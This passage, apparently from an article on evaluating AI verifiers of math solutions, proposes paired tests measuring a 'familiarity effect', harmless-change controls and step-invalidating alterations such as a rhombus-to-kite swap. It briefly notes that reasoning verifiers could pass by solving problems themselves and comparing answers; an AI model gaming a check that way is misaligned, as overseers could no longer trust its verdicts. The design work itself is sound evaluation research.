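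A low score still wouldn't prove that a familiar form was to blame, since the verifier might overlook conditions in every kind of problem. Researchers should therefore add the less usual solution, such as the one that stops at 120, and show it with both problems too. A careless verifier would miss errors in both solutions. One that relied on the familiar form would mainly miss them in the usual solution:

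Familiarity effect = share of flawed usual solutions accepted − share of flawed unusual solutions accepted

If these shares were 37% and 12%, the effect would be 25 percentage points. The two errors would need to be about equally easy to spot, which researchers could check by asking people to find them.

Reasoning models used as verifiers sometimes solve the problem themselves, as *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) found, and could pass this test by comparing answers. Requiring them to name the first error would help. A stricter test would use alterations that invalidate a step but leave the answer unchanged. For example, take this solution for the area of a rhombus with diagonals of 6 and 8:

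- Step 0: all four sides are equal, so the diagonals meet at right angles.
- Step 1: the area is half the product of the diagonals, 6 × 8 / 2 = 24.

If we replace the rhombus with a kite whose sides aren't all equal, the diagonals still meet at right angles and the area is still 24, but the reason given in step 0 is now false.

Some pairs should contain a harmless change, such as moving the round table from a restaurant to an office. These would identify verifiers that report errors just because a familiar problem is worded differently. After recording the verdict, researchers could ask the verifier whether rotations count as the same arrangement. If it answers correctly but had accepted the division by five, it interpreted the condition correctly but failed to apply it to the solution.

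Both problems in each pair should be new and private. With 200 pairs and results like those in the table, the net change would have a margin of error of plus or minus seven to eight points. Labelling the pairs would take less work than labelling natural errors, because experts would only have to confirm that the solution is sound for the original problem and that the altered condition breaks the intended step.
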